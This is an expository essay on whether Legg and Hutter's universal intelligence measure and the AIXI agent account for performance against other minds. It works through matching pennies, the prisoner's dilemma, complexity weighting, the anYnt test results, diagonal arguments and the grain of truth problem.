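# Do formal definitions of general intelligence measure performance against other minds?

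## How universal intelligence is defined, and how an opponent enters the definition

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how capable an agent is. An agent can be anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out the measure at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Each agent gets a single number, which is roughly the average reward it would collect across every environment a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones.

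If two agents have the same score, will they break even when they play each other at poker, and do equally well against a third player or as that player's partner? Other players are part of the world an agent has to cope with, so a measure that covers every computable environment should seemingly cover them too. Whether it does depends on the details of the definition, especially the step that models another player as part of the environment.

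### Building the score

Legg and Hutter start with ten definitions of human intelligence from psychology, including those of Binet, Wechsler and Sternberg. The definitions share the idea of an individual dealing with something outside itself and some notion of success. They also emphasize learning, which implies that the individual could not have known the situation in advance. Legg and Hutter informally summarize intelligence as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then represent each part of that phrase with a mathematical symbol.

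The agent, written π, is a rule that takes the whole history so far (every observation, reward and action) and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment, written μ, is the same kind of rule, but it returns the next observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The two interact only through these actions, observations and rewards. The reward conveys the goal to an agent that may not have language, as a treat does in training a dog. In Legg and Hutter's first example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, winning both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but a good agent would change its guess after a while if the coins were heavily biased.

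V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and the usual way to prevent this is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. Legg and Hutter reject this method because any constant factor limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. At 0.95 per step the limit is about 20 steps, and whatever the limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so any discounting is built into the environment and V always lies between 0 and 1.

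The average includes all computable environments, meaning those whose response probabilities a program can calculate. The responses themselves can be random, so a coin is a computable environment even though no program can predict how it lands. Legg and Hutter wanted the set to be as large as possible, but the set of all probability rules contains rules with no finite description. No computer could run those as a test, and most of them have no structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter also point out that there is no known physical process outside the computable set.

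There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. An intelligence test that marks 10 as correct rewards the use of Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter's weighting does the same on average.

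Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, written K: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. Program length depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs; a change of machine shifts K by at most a constant, though they concede that it can reorder agents. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. Put together:

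Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ with bounded total reward, and Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of π.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment can be easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. No program can compute K, so Υ is a definition and can't be administered as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to estimate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

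Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM machine that could only play chess, with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The basic learner has the higher Υ because it picks up simple regularities in almost every environment, while Deep Blue gets almost no reward outside chess. Deep Blue would still win every game of chess between them. Legg and Hutter regard the ranking as correct because they set out to measure generality, and Υ was never meant to predict the result of any particular match.

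### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design older than the measure itself. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes how it chooses an action:

1. Take every program q that could be the environment, and discard those whose outputs conflict with the history so far.
2. Give each surviving program the weight 2^(−length of q).
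3. For each policy open to the agent, add up the future reward it would earn in each surviving program, times that program's weight.
4. Take the first action of the policy with the largest total.

As AIXI gains experience, it discards wrong programs and its predictions improve. No computer can carry out this procedure. A program can approach AIXI's choice in the limit, but no one can tell when it has reached that choice.

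AIXI ranks highest under Υ because Υ measures what AIXI maximises, a simplicity-weighted expected reward. Legg and Hutter say that they derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents by intelligence, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Evidence that AIXI is a strong agent therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the proof Legg and Hutter cite that it converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so.

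The agent with the highest average score does not get the highest possible score in every environment. Hutter gives a pair of environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action 0 leads to no reward at all; in the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in, including AIXI, will do perfectly in one and get nothing in the other. A person who judges a stranger by the stranger's first remark, and never revises that judgment, is roughly this type of environment.

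### Folding the opponent into the environment

Legg and Hutter's framework consists of an agent and an environment, with no separate role for another player. Hutter reduces a two-player game to a one-player problem by making the opponent part of the environment, which supplies both the opponent's moves and the reward.

Matching pennies is the smallest game that shows how this works. Two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each cell lists the matcher's payoff first.

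| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose the agent under evaluation plays the matcher, and its opponent is a copycat that opens with a fair coin toss and then always repeats the matcher's previous move. A program can turn the copycat into an environment. In each round, it works out the copycat's move from the earlier rounds, reads the agent's move, and looks up the result. It then returns the copycat's move as the observation and the payoff as the reward. A win in round k earns a reward of 2^(−k) and a loss earns 0, so the total reward is at most 1.

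In every round after the first, the copycat plays the matcher's last move, so the matcher wins if it repeats that move and loses if it switches. A matcher that never switches wins every round after the first and has an expected total of 3/4 (half of the first round's 1/2, plus the 1/2 from all later rounds). A matcher that tosses a coin each time has an expected total of 1/2. One that alternates between heads and tails loses every round after the first and has an expected total of 1/4.

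Legg and Hutter give an example of almost the same environment, but without an opponent. It pays 2^(−k) in round k whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and they use it to show that an agent must remember its last action to find the pattern. A mismatcher would get the same payoff against the copycat. Whether the rule describes an opponent or a faulty vending machine makes no difference to V, K or the agent.

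The same construction works for any number of players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a player's environment as the game combined with everyone else's strategies, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "personal single-agent environment" for what results once the other agents' policies are specified. The other players in the environment can learn, bluff and retaliate for earlier moves, as long as each player's rule is a definite function from history to move.

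Hutter applies the idea to games like chess, with an environment that plays minimax: it always picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. An agent that knows it faces such an environment will play minimax as well. AIXI begins without the rules, so Hutter expects it to lose every game at first and to make many illegal moves. If an illegal move ends the game in a loss, AIXI quickly learns which moves are legal. It then learns which positions lose, and takes longer to lose each game until it wins a few by luck. Once it has the full rules, it would play minimax and beat every grandmaster. Against a fallible opponent, it should do better than minimax by finding and exploiting the opponent's weakness. Hutter calls this discussion informal and says quantitative results are difficult to obtain.

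### Best responses, equilibria and two kinds of game

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) translates many of these terms into game theory. An agent is a player, reward is payoff, and a policy is a strategy, which is pure if deterministic and mixed if it involves chance. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players. For example, the best response to the copycat is never to change. When an opponent is part of the environment, the agent's task is therefore to find a best response to a strategy that it may have to discover as it plays.

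A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In matching pennies, suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher then expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so heads is better if q is above one half and tails is better if it is below. The matcher has nothing to exploit only when q is one half. The same calculation for the mismatcher gives the same result, so in the only equilibrium both players choose at random with equal odds, and each expects 0. An agent facing a known, definite environment never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well, but in matching pennies a player who follows a deterministic rule loses every round once the opponent has worked it out.

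Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. In mixed-motive games the players' interests partly agree. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the customary payoffs and the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

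The copycat can also be an opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which Leike and colleagues mention in their discussion of the repeated game, cooperates first and then plays whatever its opponent played last. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 and constant cooperation earns 30. The best response is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth round, which earns 32. So a rule that is helpless in matching pennies can give a selfish player reason to cooperate until the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Folding handles both cases in the same way.

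Matching pennies also shows that two agents with equal scores can get different results against the same opponent. If the reference machine treats heads and tails alike, swapping the two labels throughout any environment produces another of equal complexity, so a matcher who always plays heads has exactly the same Υ as one who always plays tails. Against a mismatcher who always plays tails, however, the first matcher loses every round and the second wins every round.

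This is a weak objection so far, because any average hides particulars and neither of these agents is capable. Two agents with very high scores would both learn within a few rounds that the third player always plays tails. The case is harder when the third player is trying to predict them and is as good at predicting as they are.

### What Legg and Hutter say about other agents, and four separate questions

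Legg and Hutter say little directly about other minds. When they discuss a psychologist's definition of intelligence as what a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture, they remark that culture is part of the agent's environment, which makes other minds part of the environment too. They also doubt that any broader measure of performance is possible, since the sum already includes every well-defined problem.

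An IQ score places a person relative to a population. Legg and Hutter think this is unsuitable for machines, whose abilities may differ by orders of magnitude and whose population changes with the technology. They count it as a virtue of Υ that it is "independent of the performance of other possible agents", which puts all agents on one scale. The arrival of a stronger player doesn't change any existing agent's Υ, though it would change results in a league.

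They also review the Turing Ratio, a proposal by Masum and colleagues to rate AI systems by pairwise comparisons across many tasks and games, much as chess federations rate players. They object that the proposal leaves open which tasks to use and how much each should count, and they regard it as incomplete until someone specifies both. They do not object to the pairwise comparisons themselves.

So the definition allows for opponents and partners. Whether it allows for a peer, meaning another agent of about the same ability as the one being evaluated, depends on four questions that are easy to confuse.

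1. *Does the set of environments contain peers?* A folded opponent has to be a computable rule. AIXI is not one, and Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what happens when AIXI meets other instances of AIXI among the open problems.

2. *How much do peers weigh?* The copycat takes a line or two of code. A capable opponent may take a very long program, and every extra bit halves its share of the score.

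3. *Can the environment react to the agent's policy as well as its actions?* In Hutter's model the agent and the environment each keep a private work tape that the other cannot read, so the environment responds only to what the agent has done. People who know each other well respond to what the other would do, including in situations that never arise.

4. *Can one number rank agents who meet?* Υ puts all agents in a single line from lowest to highest. Results between players need not fall into a line, because A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A.

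## How much weight the measure gives to environments with other minds

Even if the set of environments includes some with capable opponents and partners, those environments affect Υ only in proportion to their weights. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) argue in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that these weights are almost zero. They compare using Legg and Hutter's weighting to evaluating agents for Mars, where agents would deal with plenty of physics but have no one to compete or cooperate with.

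Step by step, the argument is:

1. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight.
2. An environment with a capable agent in it needs a long program, because the program has to produce the agent as well as the world around it.
3. So these environments add almost nothing to Υ, and an agent's results in them hardly change its score.

The definition halves an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose a world takes 10 bits to describe and an inhabitant takes another 50. The inhabited world then weighs about a quadrillionth as much as the empty one. Adding a second inhabitant with its own program lowers the weight further, but adding a copy of the first barely lowers it, because the environment's program can reuse the description.

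A small example shows what this does to a score. Suppose there are only three environments, and the longest one contains a peer.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other agent | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No other agent | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Contains a peer | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's total is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.003125, and B's is 0.175 + 0.1 + 0.028125. Both equal 0.303125. A does terribly against the peer and B does very well, but A's lead of 0.1 in the simplest environment cancels its deficit of 0.8 against the peer, because the simplest environment has eight times the weight. Five bits is also far too few to describe an environment containing a peer. If that environment took 22 bits, a lead of one millionth in the simplest environment would make up for the largest possible deficit against the peer.

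Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite a comparison of chimpanzees and human children. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social problems. A score based almost entirely on physical problems would put the two species close together.

### How much of the score comes from tiny environments

Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues calculated in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (2012) that more than 99% of the weight falls on environments shorter than 8 bits. The figure assumes that the environments of each length n have a combined weight of 2^(−n), starting from one bit. The weights for lengths 1 to 7 then add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/128, which is 127/128, or 99.2%. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a similar illustration in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), in which roughly 16 environments of at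 most 4 bits have about 95% of the weight.

Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require any of this. A reference machine might have no working programs under 8 bits. For their approximation of Υ, Legg and Veness used a minimal programming language called BF, which has eight symbols, and added a ninth that writes a random value. If every symbol takes the same number of bits, each needs at least 4, and a program shorter than 8 bits has room for only one. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which uses a threshold of 100 bits instead, performance in environments up to that complexity almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

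So the exact threshold is an illustration, but a weaker claim holds for every machine. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) points out that some finite set of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. The infinitely many weights have a finite sum, so the environments outside some finite set must have negligible total weight. This leaves open whether the environments inside that set contain other minds.

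### Can a capable opponent be a short program?

The weight given to environments with other minds depends on how much code a capable agent needs, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't calculate how much code that is. They say that the probability of an environment with intelligent life is almost zero "for many reference UTMs" (universal Turing machines, which the definition uses as reference machines).

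Learning programs can be quite short. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. After every step, it adjusts one entry towards what happened. The central rule fits on one line. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also mention an approximation of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe and a version of Pac-Man from rewards alone, without being told the rules. Such an opponent learns its strategy during play, so the environment's program has to include the learning rule but not the strategy.

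Environments with slow opponents can get even more weight, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length and not on its running time. Go has simple rules, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note, though it is hard to play well. But a program that plays Go perfectly needs only the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation before each move. It would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose an opening move, but this doesn't reduce its weight under Υ. The perfect player has a shorter description than many mediocre Go programs full of hand-written advice.

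A program could also produce capable agents without describing them, by running simple physical laws until minds evolve. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that some computable environments contain intelligent life. But such a program also has to connect the agent under evaluation to the right part of its universe. If there are 10^60 combinations of place and time, specifying one takes about 200 bits, unless the interesting ones have a short description.

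Even in an environment that contains other minds, the agent may never meet them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two possible actions per step, in which one sequence of actions leads to a complicated region and every other sequence leads somewhere simple. If the sequence is ten steps long, an agent that moves at random finds the complicated region on average once in 1,024 attempts. An environment can therefore be formally complex but look trivial to nearly every agent that enters it.

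Capable opponents therefore probably take much less code than the argument suggests, but they matter to the measure only if their programs are a handful of bits long. A 300-bit program is only about 38 characters of text, yet its weight is 2^(−300), or about 5 × 10^(−91). On a machine that resembles an ordinary programming language, environments with capable opponents therefore still get very little weight. How little also depends on the agent being measured. A second copy of Q-learning is a peer for Q-learning and takes little code, while a peer for a human being would presumably take a lot more.

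### Choosing a machine that makes other minds cheap

A defender of Υ could reply that we are free to choose the reference machine, and should choose one on which capable agents have short programs. Such machines exist, because Hibbard proves that for any environment there is a machine that gives it a weight of one half and makes the combined weight of all other environments as small as we like. On his machine, the program "1" runs the chosen environment. The other environments keep their old programs with a string of zeros added in front, and a longer string gives them less weight.

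In the three-environment example, Hibbard's trick shortens the code for the peer's environment from 5 bits to 1. It also puts two zeros in front of the other environments' codes, which lengthens them to 4 and 5 bits. A now scores 0.125 and B scores 0.519, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weighting can matter. They pick any computable policy and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it but gives no reward after the first deviation. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment a weight of about one half and leaves only a little for all others. It meets the formal requirements for a universal weighting as well as any other does. An AIXI agent with this prior won't deviate unless it expects almost no reward from following the policy, so it never learns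 whether deviating would actually end its rewards.

A competent opponent in matching pennies would exploit a policy of always playing heads within a few rounds. Yet that policy's score gets arbitrarily close to the maximum when the dogmatic prior is used as the weighting. An AIXI built for one weighting can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

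Their result weakens both sides of the argument about other minds. The definition allows a machine that favours peers, but it also allows one that favours playing heads forever, and it gives no reason to prefer the first. The critics can claim that Υ gives little weight to peers, but only for machines that nobody has set up to include them.

Perhaps something outside the definition could guide the choice of reference machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as in reality. Other people would then appear in the test about as often as they do in life. Legg and Veness also say that such machines are much harder to develop, and they chose a very simple one for their own tests. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, including only three-dimensional space and some basic physics would not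 be enough, since Mars has those too.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also anticipate the reply about choosing a machine. They favour the Darwin-Wallace distribution, a weighting in which successful agents become more likely to appear at each step, and they accept that some machine could roughly reproduce it. But they say that finding that machine is much the same task as defining the distribution. This seems right, because somebody still has to decide which agents are common and how able they are, and building that decision into a programming language doesn't make it easier.

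### Why not drop the preference for simplicity?

Hibbard thinks Υ misapplies Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight. The razor is a rule for choosing between answers, but the environment programs in Υ serve as questions for the agent. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they deserve more weight. He doesn't think the weighting can simply be reversed, because infinitely many weights with a finite total must approach zero.

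Weighting all environments equally doesn't work either, at least in the finite case that Hibbard analyses. He proves that if environments have a fixed number of internal states, never return to an earlier state, and are weighted equally, then all agents get the same score. For every environment that gives a high reward for a certain action in a certain state, there is an otherwise identical one that gives a low reward for it, and the two cancel out. Agents therefore can't use the past to predict the future, so learning doesn't improve their scores.

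A measure of intelligence therefore has to favour environments with some regularity. Weighting by simplicity is one way to do that, but it also gives little weight to environments that contain peers. Hibbard's compromise is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum length, which excludes trivial environments and leaves a finite number. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows how to set the minimum, and that a test without simple environments can't measure agents of low ability.

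### People and Q-learning take the same test

Low weights would do little harm if the agents that excel in simple environments also excelled against peers. Υ would then rank agents correctly even though their results against each other barely affected their scores. anYnt, a project to develop formal intelligence tests that people, animals and machines can all take, provides early evidence on whether simple environments can stand in for richer ones.

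In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave one of the project's tests to Q-learning and to 20 PhD students and staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. The test had seven exercises, each on a board of three to nine cells with randomly generated connections. The player moved from cell to cell, and so did two objects called Good and Evil, which left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. Each object repeated a fixed sequence of moves and did not react to the player. The player could see the whole board, but had to work out which object was Good and where it would go next. The exercises allowed from 20 steps on the smallest board to 80 on the largest, with 350 steps across all seven.

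Moving at random would earn 0 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Q-learning earned an average of 0.259 and the people earned 0.237, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.506). Board size had no significant effect either. Both did worse when the movements of Good and Evil were more complex, and the correlation between complexity and score was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

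Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they took the tie as a sign of a problem with the test. They suspect the choice of environments is the cause, and recommend giving more weight to those that involve social abilities, reactions to the player and knowledge that builds up over time. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* develops the social part of this explanation, arguing that human intelligence adapted to surroundings where other agents were very likely to be present, but that the chance of a universal weighting producing even a slightly intelligent agent is "discouragingly remote".

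There are plenty of other possible explanations. One is preparation. Before the test, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried 400 settings of Q-learning's two parameters, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, and kept the best. The people got instructions and an unfamiliar screen of coloured squares. In a 2012 account of the same experiment, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, list several more:

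- The boards were small enough for Q-learning to store the possible situations in its table, with some success.
- The exercises were independent, so people could not carry over what they had learned from one to the next.
- The environments had no noise.
- There were few other agents, and none of them reacted to the player.

The experiment can't distinguish between these because it had no version with reactive agents. Adding reactive agents to the same boards wouldn't settle the question either, because more moving objects create many more possible situations, and a learner that relies on a table would struggle with those even if the new objects were mindless. The exercises were also only a loose sample of Legg and Hutter's environments, since the test fixed the board sizes in advance and didn't use a general-purpose language to generate the objects' behaviour.

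The experiment does show that a score from simple, nearly solitary environments can fail to separate people from a basic learning program. The test seems to have failed specifically at comparing different kinds of agent. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) tested Q-learning without human participants in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*. Q-learning's rewards followed the theoretical difficulty of the environments as expected, and the test distinguished it reasonably well from baselines such as random play.

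### Whether other versions of the measure give peers more weight

Legg and Veness's approximation, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, keeps the original bias toward simple environments. It generates random bits until they form a complete program, runs the agent in the environment the program defines, and averages the rewards over many such programs. Each extra bit makes a program half as likely to be generated, so shorter programs count for more in the average. To save computing time, Legg and Veness sample more heavily from groups of programs where results vary most, but they correct for this afterwards, so environments with capable agents gain no weight. If those environments had a combined weight of 2^(−30), a sample of a billion programs would contain about one.

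*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes a version of the measure that includes only games. This makes opponents much more common, but if games are still weighted by simplicity, most of the score will come from the simplest games against the simplest opponents.

Other researchers choose the environments by hand. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has characterised general intelligence in terms of embodied social interaction and proposed testing AI systems in a simulated preschool. Even the shortest description of a preschool is very long, so a preschool would have almost no weight in Υ, but an evaluator can still choose to use one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object that copying the surroundings of human children abandons the goal of a definition that isn't modelled on humans, and that such a test would be useless for systems far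 above human ability. Definitions based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills also depend on the evaluator, because peers count only if the chosen tasks include them.

The largest change to the weights comes from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, so called because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get an estimate. The test begins with the simplest environments. After each one, the complexity level rises or falls by a fraction equal to half the agent's average reward. An agent that averages 0.5 each time raises the level by a quarter per environment and gets from 1 to 100 in about 21 environments. The final score is the average of all rewards, so a complex environment counts as much as a simple one. The test never uses the same environment twice, which prevents an agent from memorising it.

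The anytime test also measures complexity differently, by adding the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. Very slow opponents, such as the Go program that searches every continuation, therefore no longer count as simple just because their programs are short. A response that takes 10^100 computing steps adds about 332 bits.

So program length no longer excludes peers from the score, but a long program may not contain any. The most general set of environments that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest allows objects that react to the player, but their behaviour is generated at random in a general-purpose language, and random behaviour is rarely good play. After building their first test, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues remarked that it is very difficult to get any kind of social behaviour from agents created from scratch.

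## Why the set of computable environments leaves out an equal opponent

Changing the weights only helps with opponents in the set of environments. Legg and Hutter's set leaves out any opponent as capable as AIXI, the agent with the highest score, even though it includes every opponent whose strategy a program can carry out, which seems to cover anything anyone could build. The game of matching pennies shows why.

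### The predictor and the evader

Suppose the matcher is a deterministic program that predicts the mismatcher's next move from the earlier rounds and then plays that move. Call it the predictor. Anyone who has its code can write an opponent for it, the evader, which does two things each round:

1. Run the predictor on the history so far to find out what it will play.
2. Play the opposite.

The predictor loses every round. This is a diagonal argument, which constructs a case that defeats each item on a list to prove that none of them can do a certain job.

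For example, take a predictor that expects whichever move its opponent has played more often, and guesses heads when the counts are equal. It guesses heads in round 1, so the evader plays tails. Tails is now ahead, so the predictor guesses tails and the evader plays heads. The counts are equal again, and the cycle repeats. The evader alternates between tails and heads forever, and the predictor is wrong every time even though the pattern is simple. A programmer could add a rule that detects alternation, but the improved predictor is a new program, and another evader can defeat it in the same way.

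An agent can beat any of these evaders by running the same predictor and playing the opposite of its guess, which matches the evader's move in every round. So the predictor is losing a game that another agent could win. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) proves more generally that no learning algorithm can win every winnable game if the opposition has enough information. The proof is closely related to Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A program that could do this would make it possible to build an algorithm that wins every winnable game, which the 2020 result rules out.

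### Two players who simulate each other

If each player has the other's code, the predictor runs the evader to find out its move, but the evader starts by running the predictor, which starts by running the evader, so neither ever chooses a move. David Dowe discusses this deadlock as the "elusive model paradox". Wyeth and colleagues, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare it to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, which they point out is a game of matching pennies. In the scene, Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley expects Vizzini to think about Westley.

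Faster computers don't help, because a program that runs another to the end and then acts on the result takes more steps than the one it runs. The predictor and the evader can't each take more steps than the other, so at most one of them can simulate the other in full.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that if a player had a method for working out a program's output without running it, a program could apply that method to itself and return the opposite of the answer, which is a version of the liar's paradox. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds the same paradox in rock-paper-scissors when both players are trying to win and can predict each other better than chance.

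### What a coin toss changes

So far both players have been deterministic. If the matcher instead tosses a fair coin each round, which is its equilibrium strategy, the evader gains nothing by running the matcher's program, and the matcher wins half the rounds on average. No matcher can average more than that against its own evader, because the evader can always choose the move that the matcher is less likely to play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equivalent strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

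A coin tosser wins only half its rounds against any opponent, even one who always plays tails. A matcher that learns from experience would win nearly every round against that player. A matcher could compromise by playing tails 60% of the time after seeing a lot of tails. It would then win 60% of its rounds against the player who always plays tails, but only 40% against its own evader.

### AIXI against AIXI

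The diagonal argument also applies to ideal learners. Suppose a program could learn every computable sequence, making only finitely many wrong predictions on each. Its evader would produce a computable sequence that the program predicts wrongly at every step. No such program can exist, so an agent that can learn everything computable can't be computable. According to Leike and colleagues, a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities on evidence, usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

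Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of reference machine. Programs can converge on actions nearly as good as AIXI's, but not, in general, on its exact actions.

An environment that contains AIXI as an opponent is therefore generally not computable either, though there may be exceptions if AIXI happens to follow a computable pattern in a particular game. AIXI gives weight only to computable environments, so it gives none to the incomputable ones. The proofs that AIXI learns to perform well assume that the true environment has some weight. When AIXI plays AIXI, this assumption fails for both players, so the proofs give no reason to expect that they will play well, though they might. Υ also leaves out these environments, because it adds up rewards over computable environments only.

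Adding AIXI to its own set of environments doesn't easily solve this, because the agent that reasons over the larger set is a new and more powerful agent, which that set may also leave out. *Embedded Agency* describes the general difficulty that, when there are many agents, it is no longer possible to treat each as larger than its world. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares looks for versions of Solomonoff's and Hutter's problems that suit an agent inside an environment larger than itself.

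AIXI has another disadvantage in matching pennies, because it starts without the rule that both players choose at the same time. If it loses the first 20 rounds, they all fit a very short program in which the other side always chooses the opposite of AIXI's choice. Every move is equally bad in that environment, so AIXI might calculate no benefit from tossing a coin.

### Beating AIXI with a finite table

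A computable opponent can still beat AIXI for any finite number of steps. Hibbard uses a finite table of what AIXI would do in the first n steps to construct an environment that gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each of those steps, and an agent that gets a reward of 1 at each. A program can contain any finite table, so the environment is computable even though AIXI is not. The program exists even though we have no general way to fill in the table.

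In matching pennies, a fixed list of n moves is enough to beat AIXI for n rounds. AIXI's first move is fixed, so the list starts with the opposite move. That determines the history AIXI sees and therefore its second move, which the list also opposes, and so on. The opponent plays the listed moves in order, regardless of what the other player does. Suppose a win in round k earns 2^(−k), as in the copycat example. With ten listed moves, AIXI earns at most 1/1024 out of a possible total of 1, while an agent that matches the list earns at least 1023/1024.

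AIXI still has the highest Υ if AIXI and Υ use the same reference machine. A list of n arbitrary moves takes about n bits, so each extra round roughly halves the environment's weight. Hibbard's other agent can overtake AIXI only if someone changes the machine used for scoring after AIXI has been built, for example to one that gives this environment a weight of one half. The opponent with the list isn't AIXI's equal either, because its list has no move for round n + 1.

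### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists encountered a similar problem when they asked whether players can learn to predict each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that they can, under certain conditions. The players repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, updates them after every round, and plays a best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer also assume a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Under these conditions, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

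The grain of truth can be very small. Suppose a player gives a probability of 1/1000 to an opponent who always plays tails, and 999/1000 to one who tosses a fair coin. After ten tails in a row, the probability of the first opponent rises to about 51%, and after twenty to 99.9%. If that probability had started at zero, no evidence would have raised it.

The other players are hard to model because they are also learning and playing best responses. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Hutter called it probably the hardest problem in game theory. A single Nash equilibrium, with one strategy for each player, technically qualifies but leaves nothing to learn. The set of all strategies includes every best response, but it is too large for every strategy to have positive probability.

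Wyeth and colleagues explain an example from Kalai and Lehrer that does work, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round and defects from then on, except for one that never defects first. All of them defect forever once either player has defected.

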